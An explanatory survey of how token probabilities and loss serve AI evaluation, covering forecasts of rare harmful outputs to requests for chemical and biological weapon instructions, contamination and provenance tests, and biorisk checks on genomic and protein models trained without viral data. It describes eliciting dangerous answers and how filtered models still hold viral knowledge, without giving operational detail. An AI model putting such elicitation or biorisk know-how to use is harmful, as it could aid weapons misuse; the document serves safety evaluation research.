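An evaluator who receives only text can estimate the probability of an output by repeating the prompt and counting how often the output appears. This takes many samples when the probability is small, and an evaluator who counts zero learns little about how small it is. An evaluator with token probabilities can often read the probability directly. Researchers have used token probabilities to make test scores more precise, estimate the chance of rare outputs, look for early signs of an ability, detect leaked test questions and check which model a service is running.

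### Smaller error bars

A model that samples its answers may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Its test score therefore depends partly on luck, as well as on which questions the test happens to contain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of error. Let xᵢ be the model's probability of answering question i correctly, and treat the n questions as a random draw from a larger pool. If the model answers each question once, the variance of its average score is:

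[Var(x) + average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)] / n

Let xᵢ be the probability that the model answers question i correctly. If an evaluator samples one answer per question and scores it 1 or 0, the variance of the scores is Var(x), which comes from the choice of questions, plus the average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), which comes from sampling the answers. If x is spread evenly from 0 to 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and the average of x(1 − x) is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Using the probability of the right answer as the score removes the 1/6. With 300 questions, the standard error then falls from √(0.25 / 300), or 2.9 percentage points, to √(0.0833 / 300), or 1.7 points. Reaching 1.7 points with one sampled answer per question would take 900 questions.

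An evaluator without token probabilities can sample several answers to each question instead. In this example, K answers per question multiply the variance by (1 + 2/K) / 3:

| Score for each question | Standard error, 300 questions (points) |
|---|---|
| One sampled answer | 2.9 |
| Average of two answers | 2.4 |
| Average of four answers | 2.0 |
| Average of ten answers | 1.8 |
| Probability of the right answer | 1.7 |

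Token probabilities therefore mainly save money here, since ten samples give nearly the same precision. Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute. The model's answers become repeatable, so each question scores 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and resampling cannot reduce the standard error below 2.9 points. A temperature of zero can also shift the average. If x is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 on true-or-false questions, the expected score rises from 67 to 75 percent.

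Reading probabilities reduces the standard error less when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer to most questions, as many assistants do. If x is 0.99 on half the questions and 0.01 on the rest, the standard error falls only from 2.89 to 2.83 points.

Removing the sampling noise also makes it easier to compare two models on the same questions. Suppose their probabilities of success have a correlation of 0.5 and difficulty is again spread evenly. Comparing them question by question lowers the standard error of the difference from 4.1 to 3.7 points with sampled answers, and from 2.4 to 1.7 points with probabilities. The reduction with probabilities halves the variance, which agrees with the formula in Miller's article but not with its text, which gives a reduction of a third.

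The method fails when the model reasons before answering, because the probability of the answer then depends on the particular reasoning it generated. In such cases, Miller recommends sampling several complete responses per question.

### The chance of a rare output

If an output has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-million output, that chance reaches 95 percent at about 3 million samples. An evaluator who can score supplied text can get the probability of a specified output from a single run of the model.

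*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses token probabilities to measure how likely a model is to continue a passage from a book word for word. The paper points out that a continuation can be improbable as a whole even when each of its tokens is likely. A 50-token continuation with a probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. At 0.5 per token, the total is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is far too small to measure by sampling.

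The probability of one wording is only a lower bound on the probability of a behaviour that can take many forms. If 1,000 wordings of the same dangerous instructions each have a probability of one in a million, together they have a probability of one in a thousand. A tiny probability for one harmful sentence is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

Rare outputs matter because a deployed model may process billions of requests a day, while a safety test usually contains hundreds or thousands of prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to extrapolate from one to the other. They measured each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour. Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest values. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt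 in n exceeds. Their method assumes a power law, which they fit to the ten highest values in the test:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

For example, suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10^(−4.8). The tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by 0.8. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent will be −3.84 at 10,000 prompts and −3.07 at 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore about 1 in 1,200, which is much higher than the probability for any prompt in the original test.

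Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers then measured the probability of one specified harmful answer, or of a key word within it, in two Claude models and their base models. They forecast results for 10,000 or more prompts from tests with 100 to 1,000. For comparison, they also fitted a simple bell-shaped distribution to all the test prompts. The average errors, in powers of ten, were:

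| Quantity forecast | Power law for the worst prompts | Bell-shaped distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set threshold (1,000 test prompts) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. But 72 percent of forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have missed by much more. When the researchers extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The power law underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the bell-shaped distribution. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can falsely reassure a developer.

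The chance of at least one harmful answer across many prompts can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to produce one. With one reply per prompt, this chance is 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that prompt i elicits a harmful answer. If 500,000 prompts each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 99.3 percent.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku that allowed for different wordings. They sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and counted every reply that contained the key word. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten. Extrapolation can therefore work without token probabilities, but here it took at least a million replies. Counting key words is also imperfect, because a reply can contain the word without giving useful instructions.

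The forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, but real attackers adapt to the model. The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

### Rare inputs and importance sampling

An output can also be rare because few inputs trigger it. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using transformers with one, two and four layers that always choose their most likely token, so that only the input is random. They tried to estimate how often a random input would make the model choose a particular token. The true probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Finding them took about 4.3 billion random inputs, while each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

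Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that favours the rare event and then corrects for the change. Suppose the event normally occurs once in a million inputs but once in ten under the altered distribution. If each input that triggers it is 100,000 times as likely as before, the evaluator counts each occurrence as 1/100,000. The estimate is 0.1 / 100,000, or one in a million.

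Other methods fitted a distribution to the model's logits or internal values and extrapolated into its tail. They were less accurate than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling. The importance sampling methods also used gradients, so they need access to more than token probabilities.

In a later study, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, because it found no input that triggered them. The best of the earlier extrapolation methods tended to overestimate. Their new method breaks a rare event into likelier steps, just as a one-in-a-million event can be broken into six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. It was often the most accurate method when overestimates and underestimates mattered equally. When underestimates were penalized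 much more heavily, the method that overestimated could do better, so cautious safety auditors might prefer it. Both studies covered only single tokens in small models, while the behaviours that worry evaluators usually involve long outputs or a series of actions.

### Early signs of an ability

A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts will almost certainly score zero on 100 attempts, and one that solves it once in a thousand probably will too. Their log-probabilities for the right answer differ by 6.9 nats, but all-or-nothing scoring hides this progress. Wei and colleagues noticed such hidden progress but found no straightforward way to predict the later jump in performance from it, so evaluators may not be able to use the probability as a warning that an ability is coming.

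Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, measured how much earlier in training the log-probability of the right answer rises than accuracy does. The experiment used transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, and eight tasks such as sorting, addition and multiplication, each at three levels of difficulty. At frequent intervals, Billa recorded both measures on 1,000 examples of each task. On every task, accuracy took 3 to 15 times as much training to reach 50 percent as the log-probability took to pass its midpoint. When the log-probability passed its midpoint, accuracy was typically between 0 and 15 percent.

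The smallest model, for example, reached 50 percent on medium-difficulty multiplication at training step 6,900. If the log-probability reached its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier, that midpoint would fall between steps 460 and 2,300.

The experiment cannot show how often a rising probability is a false alarm, because 142 of the 144 combinations of task, difficulty and model size eventually reached 50 percent accuracy, and training on one of the other two ended early. Lead times also varied too widely to predict when an ability will appear. Billa defined the acquisition of an ability by accuracy because a model whose log-probability has passed its midpoint usually still cannot do the task.

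Evaluators can also use token probabilities from small models to predict which training data will produce the best large model. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 text collections to test whether small models' results could predict which of two collections would produce the better model with 1 billion parameters. Predictions based on the small models' scores on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, were little better than guessing. About 80 percent of predictions were correct when they were based instead on the probability that the small models assigned to the right answer.

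On two mathematics benchmarks, the same change brought no such gain: small models' probabilities predicted large models' probabilities but not their scores. Magnusson and colleagues also found that the total probability of all the listed options, right and wrong, often worked as well as the probability of the right one. They suggest that this total may show how familiar a model is with the test's subject. A rise in probability can therefore reflect familiarity with the subject without any ability to choose the right answer.

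One advantage of using probabilities is that they fluctuate less during training. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst of a group of models, and its noise as the variation in one model's score over the last part of training, with both divided by the average score. It compares the usual scores with bits per byte on the correct answers. It also uses models of up to 1 billion parameters to forecast each measure for a model with 13 billion:

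| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits per byte | Forecast error, usual score (%) | Forecast error, bits per byte (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 23.6 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 38.6 | 5.9 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 7.6 | 27.8 |

Bits per byte had the higher signal-to-noise ratio on all four benchmarks, but the forecast for SQuAD was much worse. A developer also cannot tell from an accurate forecast of bits per byte how many questions the larger model will get right.

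Probabilities of a model's own answers have a similar weakness. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) tested whether answers with higher log-probabilities were more often correct on six benchmarks. The relationship varied in strength and direction between benchmarks, and was generally stronger where the models were more accurate. Log-probabilities are therefore least useful where a model rarely succeeds, which is where evaluators most want an early sign of ability. A rising probability is a reason to test the model more thoroughly, but an ability may be close even if the probability stays flat.

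### Leaked test questions

If a model trained on the questions in a benchmark, its score may reflect memory instead of ability. Evaluators can check for this by measuring the model's loss on the benchmark, since an unusually low value suggests a leak. Plain or formulaic questions have a low loss even for a model that has never seen them, so evaluators need a comparison, such as new questions of the same type and difficulty, to judge whether a loss is unusually low.

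If a benchmark lists its questions in an arbitrary order, a model that has memorised the file may give that order a lower loss than other orders. An evaluator can test for this by measuring the loss on the original order and on 99 random shuffles, a comparison that does not depend on the questions' difficulty. If the model was not trained on the file, the original order would have the lowest loss of the 100 only 1 percent of the time. The test fails if the developer shuffled the questions before training or if the published order was meaningful, for example from easy to hard.

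Both checks require the loss on supplied text. *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* (2024) proposes a workaround for services that return only the probability of the token the model chose. If the model continues "She filled the" with "kettle" but the test document has "bath", the probability of "bath" is missing, and the workaround replaces it with a fixed low value. This makes a calculation possible, but a word that was almost as probable as the chosen one gets the same value as a word with a probability near zero.

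Such tests have not proved reliable in general. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that loss and order tests often miss leaks or rely on narrow assumptions. Models train on huge amounts of text and usually see each document only once, so a single document leaves little trace. The paper proposes measuring how examples in the prompt change a model's confidence, and reports that this method avoids these problems.

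Tests without access to a model's internals have done worse. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki and Kanoulas, 2026) compared several black-box methods for telling whether a document was in a model's training data. On several models, every method had an AUROC (another name for AUC) of about 0.5, which is about the same as guessing. Perfect separation would give 1. More advanced models produced more correct detections but also more false alarms.

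A test can have a good AUROC without detecting any memory of the text. If the training documents are older than the others, the test can separate the two groups by their dates or topics. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark for comparing these tests while controlling for confounders. A very low loss on a benchmark is still a reason to investigate, but an ordinary loss does not rule out a leak. Writing new questions is safer than relying on either result.

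### Which model a service is running

Customers learn little about a service from an evaluation of a model it doesn't run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. A provider might use a quantized version of the advertised model, replace the model for only some requests, or switch back to the advertised model when it detects a benchmark. Similar models can give similar replies, so a few samples may not reveal the change.

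In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Kim and Lee reported how much an auditor can learn without choosing the prompts. They tested 182 model variants from six families by looking for a gap in the likelihood of a sequence, using one log-probability for each token. The method's AUROC for telling descendants of a known model from similar models in the same family ranged from 0.85 to 1.00. At 0.85, a descendant would score lower than a non-descendant in about 15 percent of pairs.

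Without log-probabilities, the signal disappeared. Even with them, the method could not identify which descendant a service was running or reconstruct how the variants were related, and it could be defeated by a system prompt designed for that purpose. Kim and Lee therefore recommend using it to decide which services to investigate, not as proof of a violation.

Checking whether a service has changed is easier than identifying its model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a service the single letter "x", ask for one token and record the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. These vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the provider processes each request together with others. The researchers therefore repeat the request and average the results for each token. They then compare the averages from two periods:

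S = (1/V) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here V is the number of different tokens returned, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the two periods. To judge whether S is larger than chance would explain, evaluators repeatedly shuffle the requests between the periods and recalculate S.

They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models, made by fine-tuning, removing parameters or adding random noise. It could detect as little as one step of ordinary fine-tuning, though a lighter form that changes the parameters much less was hard for every method to detect. The overall results, with the cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices, were:

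| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of sampled replies | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95 percent confidence intervals for log-probabilities and algebra questions overlap widely, so the clearest advantage of log-probabilities over the algebra test is their lower cost. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (a particular model at a particular provider) for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The researchers could not confirm any of them. Two providers declined to give details, though one said it made changes regularly, and two others did not reply.

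The method cannot distinguish a change of model from a change of hardware or software. A provider could also recognise the one-letter prompt and return a stored response. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers. This minimum makes each check more expensive. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, or 23 percent, returned log-probabilities.

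Auditors can also test a service without its token probabilities if they can choose the prompts or have a copy of the advertised model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* compares text outputs from over 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters to detect which were derived from another model. Its method found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of the models it flagged were in fact derived. *API-TAIL* (2026) has the auditor run the advertised open-weight model and use it to score the service's replies, so the service doesn't need to return any probabilities. The test still has to allow for legitimate differences in temperature, system prompts and software. It also can't be used for a closed model unless the developer gives the auditor access to the weights.

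A developer who suspects that someone has copied its model can check whether the probabilities the suspect model assigns to the developer's training passages correlate with their order in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this test, which works because models tend to remember text from late in training better than text from early on. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model's probabilities should have no correlation with that order, so a significant correlation is evidence of copying. The paper applies the test to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo. For services that return only text, it estimates the probabilities by repeated sampling. The estimates need only rank the passages in roughly the right order, which they did in a test on OLMo. However, with 3 million passages and up to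 16 samples of each, this could take 48 million requests.

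## Loss on viral sequences as a biosecurity test

Most tests for dangerous capabilities grade a model's answers to questions or its performance on tasks. With models of DNA and proteins, researchers have instead measured loss on hazardous viral sequences. These biological foundation models learn from genetic sequences much as base language models learn from text. They can help scientists understand diseases and develop treatments, but someone might also use them to make a virus more harmful.

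Loss is easier to interpret for biological sequence models than for assistants. Sequence models are normally trained only to predict sequences, so they do not refuse requests or reason before answering. A genome also has no alternative wordings whose probabilities must be added together. Developers typically publish the weights, so outside evaluators can calculate the loss on any sequence. It is still difficult to establish whether a model that predicts a virus's sequence well could help someone do harm.

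### Perplexity with four letters

DNA is a chain of units called nucleotides, which come in four kinds: A, C, G and T. The New York Times (2026) compares the chain to a line of text whose grammar biologists have only partly worked out. A genomic model reads part of a sequence and gives each of the four letters a probability of coming next. The formulas for loss and perplexity are the same as for text, with nucleotides in place of tokens.

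A model that guesses at random gives every letter a probability of 0.25. Its loss is 2 bits per letter and its perplexity is 4. Some invented models show how other scores can arise:

| Model's predictions | Loss (bits per letter) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for every letter | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.3 each for A and T, 0.2 each for C and G, matching their frequencies | 1.97 | 3.92 |
| 0.4 for the true letter every time | 1.32 | 2.50 |
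| 0.85 for one letter and 0.05 for each of the others, with the favourite right half the time | 2.28 | 4.85 |

The last model does worse than guessing because it is overconfident. A perplexity of 4, the score for complete uncertainty, is therefore not the worst possible score.

Small differences in perplexity can add up over a long sequence. Lowering it from 3.9 to 3.6 reduces the loss by only 0.12 bits per letter, but by about 1,155 bits over 10,000 letters. A model that achieves this has clearly learned something about the sequence, though not necessarily anything about how the virus works. If half of a sequence consists of repeats, and a model gives each correct letter there a probability of 0.99 but assigns equal probability to all four letters in the other half, its perplexity is 2.01 even though it has only recognised repetition.

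Proteins are chains of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 20. Some protein models do not predict from left to right. They hide one amino acid at a time and predict it from the rest of the chain on both sides. For a chain of n amino acids, the loss is:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | all the other amino acids)

The exponential of this loss is called pseudo-perplexity. It cannot be converted into the probability of the whole chain, because each prediction uses letters that are hidden in other predictions. It is therefore not comparable with perplexity, even on the same protein. For example, suppose a language has only two texts, AA and BB, which are equally common. A model that reads from left to right gives the first letter a probability of 0.5 and the second a probability of 1, so its perplexity is 1.41. A model that predicts each letter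 from the other gives both a probability of 1, so its pseudo-perplexity is 1.

### The viruses left out of Evo 2

Evo 2 is a genomic model from the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, and its partners. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on 9 trillion nucleotides from all domains of life. The model can read up to a million nucleotides at once and treats each one as a token, so comparing it with other single-nucleotide models avoids the problem of different tokenizers. The developers published the parameters, training code and training data.

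The model's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from its training data but kept viruses that infect bacteria. They wanted to prevent the model from learning about viruses that could harm people while keeping it useful for other biology. Developers of text models also filter out hazardous material, but filtering seems especially suitable for genomes because databases label most sequences by organism.

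Evo 2's developers cited its high perplexity on the excluded viruses as evidence that the filtering had worked. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers also tested how well the model predicted the effects of mutations, how often it succeeded in generating viral proteins, and whether its results showed ancestry bias. The model predicted the effects of mutations in human viruses poorly, which the developers took as further evidence that it had learned little about those viruses.

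Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, cite the exclusion to show that training data shapes what a model can do. They point out that models trained on private data are therefore hard for outsiders to assess.

But Evo 2 has no published counterpart trained on the same data plus the missing viruses, so an evaluator cannot tell how much of the high perplexity came from the exclusion. Some sequences are harder to predict than others, and nobody knows the entropy of a viral genome, just as nobody knows the entropy of English. Suppose a filtered model has a perplexity of 3.8 on a group of viruses. The filtering would have made little difference to prediction if an unfiltered counterpart scored 3.7, but a large difference if it scored 2.9.

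### Knowledge that output probabilities miss

Wei and colleagues created BioRiskEval, a set of three tests for models of this kind, and applied it to the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion parameters. The tests cover increasingly practical kinds of knowledge:

| Test | Data | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence modelling | 10,247,388 sequences from viruses found in humans | Perplexity |
| Mutation effects | 156,178 mutants from 16 laboratory datasets | Rank correlation with measured effects |
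| Virulence | 369 records of influenza A in mice | Correlation with the measured lethal dose |

The sequences in the first test represent 1,795 species in 57 families. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, so viruses that laboratories have sequenced many times could dominate an overall average. Reporting perplexity separately for each species or family avoids this problem, and the collection is detailed enough to allow it.

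For comparison, Wei and colleagues measured perplexity on harmless DNA from Evo 2's training data. This shows whether the model predicts viruses as well as familiar material, but it doesn't separate the effect of the kind of DNA from the effect of having trained on the harmless sequences.

The mutation test uses laboratory experiments that measured how well many variants of a viral protein grew, attached to their target or performed some other function. The evaluator scores each mutated sequence by adding up the log-probabilities that the model gives to its letters. Evolution tends to remove damaging mutations, so a model that has learned which changes survive should give damaged sequences lower probabilities. The evaluator then ranks the mutants by score and compares the ranking with the laboratory results. A rank correlation of 1 means that the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means that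 they are unrelated.

Evo 2's output probabilities had an average correlation of 0.034. If both sets of scores followed a bell-shaped distribution, a correlation this weak would put about 51 percent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 percent for guessing. BioRiskEval also ignores the sign of each correlation, so a dataset on which the model ranked mutants backwards would still raise the average. By this measure, Wei and colleagues found almost no useful knowledge of mutations in the outputs, as the developers had reported.

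They then examined the many internal values that the model computes as it processes a sequence, only some of which strongly affect the next letter. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies these values by weights and adds the results. Researchers choose the weights using examples with known answers, then test the formula on other examples. If it predicts well, the internal values contain relevant information, whether or not the model's output probabilities reflect it. An evaluator needs white-box access to do this.

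Probes on the original Evo 2 reached a correlation of 0.151 or 0.159, depending on how the researchers chose the layer. An ESM-2 protein model with 650 million parameters, whose developers had not filtered out these viruses, scored similarly. By the same bell-curve approximation, a correlation of 0.159 means that about 55 percent of pairs are in the right order. This correlation is weak, but it is more than four times the one from Evo 2's outputs.

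However, the probes learned from 5,600 measured mutations and used another 1,400 for checking, whereas the output score used no laboratory measurements. Part of the improvement could therefore have come from those measurements. To estimate how much, Wei and colleagues ran the same procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, a text model not trained as a genomic model. Evo 2's best result was 52.8 percent higher than Llama's, which puts Llama's correlation at about 0.10.

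Llama's score suggests that a probe can get much of the signal from the measurements and from general patterns in strings of letters. Evo 2's advantage over Llama, about 0.055, better indicates what its biological training contributed. That training included no viruses from the excluded groups, so some of what the model learned from other organisms seems to apply to viruses.

The virulence test compares predictions with the dose of a virus that kills half the animals in an experiment. The best probe on Evo 2 had a correlation of 0.46 on 332 test records after learning from only 37. This correlation was 77 percent higher than Llama's best, which implies about 0.26 for Llama. At 0.46, a straight-line prediction would account for about 21 percent of the variation in the measurements.

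The figure of 0.46 is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best-performing layer, although the researchers chose Llama's best layer too. Related strains may also have similar virulence, and a probe could exploit this by recognising relatives. Wei and colleagues considered whether differences between groups of genomes had inflated the result. They argued that this concern does not directly apply because they predicted a continuous quantity from whole genomes. They also said that generalising from underlying features of the sequences is exactly what causes concern about misuse.

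They also compared versions of Evo 2 that differed greatly in their perplexity on influenza sequences. The best virulence correlation differed by only about 5 percent, so lower perplexity had barely improved the more worrying ability. The researchers concluded that perplexity may be a poor proxy for the information about virulence that a model has learned.

The study contradicts the claim that a model with high perplexity on a group of viruses contains no useful information about them. It does not show that Evo 2 is useful as a weapon. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a summary for general readers by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, calls the model's predictions too modest and unreliable for that purpose. The virulence results also cover only a single type of virus in a single animal.

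### Filtered and unfiltered models compared

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) compares matched protein models trained with and without viral data, a comparison that was missing for Evo 2. The researchers, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, used the ESM-2 design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and gave every model the same amount of training.

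The full training set had about 49.5 million proteins. The researchers made four filtered versions:

| Proteins removed | Number | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| From virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| From virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| From all viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| From all viruses, plus similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

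The fourth filter is so much larger because many proteins in cells resemble viral ones. At the largest size, the researchers trained only the unfiltered model and the models with the two broadest filters.

They measured loss on 5,161 viral proteins and 3,000 others that they had kept out of training. For mutations, they compared the probability of the original amino acid a with that of its replacement b:

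score = log p(b | rest of the protein) − log p(a | rest of the protein)

If the model gives the original a probability of 0.6 and the replacement 0.03, the score is log 0.05, or −3.0 in nats. A more negative score predicts a more harmful mutation. The researchers tested these scores against 31 sets of laboratory measurements on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins. They kept the sign of each correlation, so ranking mutations backward lowered a model's result.

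A third test asked which amino acids lie close together when a protein folds, even though they are far apart in the chain. The researchers predicted these contacts with a simple probe on the model's internal values, which they had fitted to non-viral proteins. Removing all viral proteins had these effects on the models' performance on viruses:

| Parameters | Loss | Mutation correlation | Contact precision (percentage points) |
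|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | Higher | No significant change | No material fall |
| 35 million | Higher | No significant change | No material fall |
| 150 million | Higher | No significant change | −1.58 |
| 650 million | Higher | −0.068 | −1.70 |
| 3 billion | Higher | −0.124 | −2.80 |

Filtering had its largest effect on the largest models, as measured by both loss and mutation prediction. It made little difference on non-viral proteins by either measure, and the loss on them changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size. The filters were therefore selective, as a developer would want.

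For the three smaller sizes, filtering raised the loss but did not make mutation prediction significantly worse. An evaluator who saw only the loss might have concluded that filtering had removed a useful ability from these models. One reason the two measures disagreed is that the small models had less ability to lose, since the unfiltered models' correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 from the smallest size to the largest. The loss test is also more sensitive, because it averages over thousands of proteins, while the mutation test has only 31 sets of viral measurements.

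There is also a reason in the arithmetic, the same one that Clarkson and Robinson found in speech recognition. Loss ignores how the model divides probability among the alternatives, which here are the mutations it has to rank. These invented predictions for one position show the effect:

| | Original | Harmless mutation | Damaging mutation | Loss (nats) | Mutations ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
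| Model A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.51 | No |

Model B has the lower loss but gets the mutations in the wrong order.

Models trained without viral sequences still improved on viral mutations as model size increased, but less than unfiltered models did. Between the smallest and largest sizes, their correlation rose by 0.071, or 36 percent of the unfiltered models' gain. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 60 percent. On non-viral proteins, their gain was 99 percent of the unfiltered models' gain. Larger models evidently learned something from other organisms that also applied to viruses, which is consistent with the signal that probes found in Evo 2.

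In BioRiskEval, Wei and colleagues found that a filtered Evo 2 model still contained information about viruses, but they had no unfiltered version to compare it with. The contact results from Maiwald and colleagues show that filtering reduced the information in the models' internal values as well as in their outputs. A probe may therefore still find some signal even if filtering has removed much of the information.

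### One family behind most of the change

An average over all viruses can hide large differences between viral families. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viruses, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5 percent of the total increase in loss across families with at least 20 test sequences. Retroviruses were also the family that the unfiltered model predicted best, with a loss of 1.05 nats per amino acid (a pseudo-perplexity of 2.9), compared with 1.64 nats (5.2) for the next-best family.

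Retroviruses also accounted for much of the fall in the mutation results. Their average correlation fell by 0.342 over six sets of measurements, and they were the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any fall. Across the other 25 sets, the average fall works out at about 0.07, and one family with nine sets showed a fall of only 0.018. The overall fall of 0.124 is therefore a poor guide to how filtering affected any particular virus.

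This concentration matters for biosecurity because most of the increase in loss came from human viruses that are not on the government control lists the researchers used to identify pathogens of concern. A developer could truthfully report a clear increase in average viral loss even if loss had risen much less for the viruses that worry governments most. Reporting loss separately for each family would show this difference, although small families would need more test sequences for reliable figures.

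A broader filter increased the loss further, but not in proportion to the data removed. At 650 million parameters, removing only the families that infect humans raised the average loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats. Removing all viruses and similar proteins took out 42 times as many sequences and raised the loss by 0.161 nats. These increases correspond to pseudo-perplexities about 11 and 17 percent higher than the unfiltered model's. The two narrower filters raised the loss mainly on the families they removed.

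Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so some differences between sizes could be due to chance. They also used only one model design, which predicts viral proteins less well than some other protein models. They stopped training after 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The effect of filtering on loss was still growing at that point, so longer training might have produced larger differences.

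### Interpreting low and high perplexity

Low perplexity on viral sequences indicates that the model has learned patterns in them, unless repetition or memorised near-copies explain the score. It is a good reason to run further tests, especially if the developer meant to exclude those viruses from the training data. It does not show that the model can predict which mutations make a virus more dangerous, or that the sequences it generates would work.

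A high perplexity shows that this version's output probabilities predict the sequences poorly. To attribute this to filtering, the evaluator needs an unfiltered model of the same design and size. To conclude that the model lacks useful knowledge, the evaluator also needs to test mutation prediction directly and examine the model's internal values. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) and both of the studies above found that further training can restore at least some of the lost performance. Trump and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluations account for what a model might gain from additional biological data.

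No threshold connects either result to a level of danger. Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet converts a change in loss, mutation correlation or contact precision into biological risk for models of this kind. Their results at different model sizes suggest that a 0.1 nat increase in loss might accompany a significant drop in useful ability in one model and none in another.

Laboratory evidence can show whether a prediction is true of real organisms. The mutation tests use it when they compare the model's scores with measured effects, but tests of generated sequences have often lacked it. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, a commentary written soon after Evo 2's release, observed that these tests mostly compared the statistical properties of generated and real genomes. It added that many resembled tests of recall, because the model could do well by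 reproducing sequences similar to its training data.

Experiments can test whether a generated sequence functions or only resembles natural ones. For example, Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2, guided by other predictive models, to design DNA that would be tightly packed in some places and accessible in others, and confirmed the pattern experimentally. Perplexity alone could not have established that the designs worked. The result applies to Evo 2 combined with the models that guided it, and does not show that Evo 2 could design a working virus.

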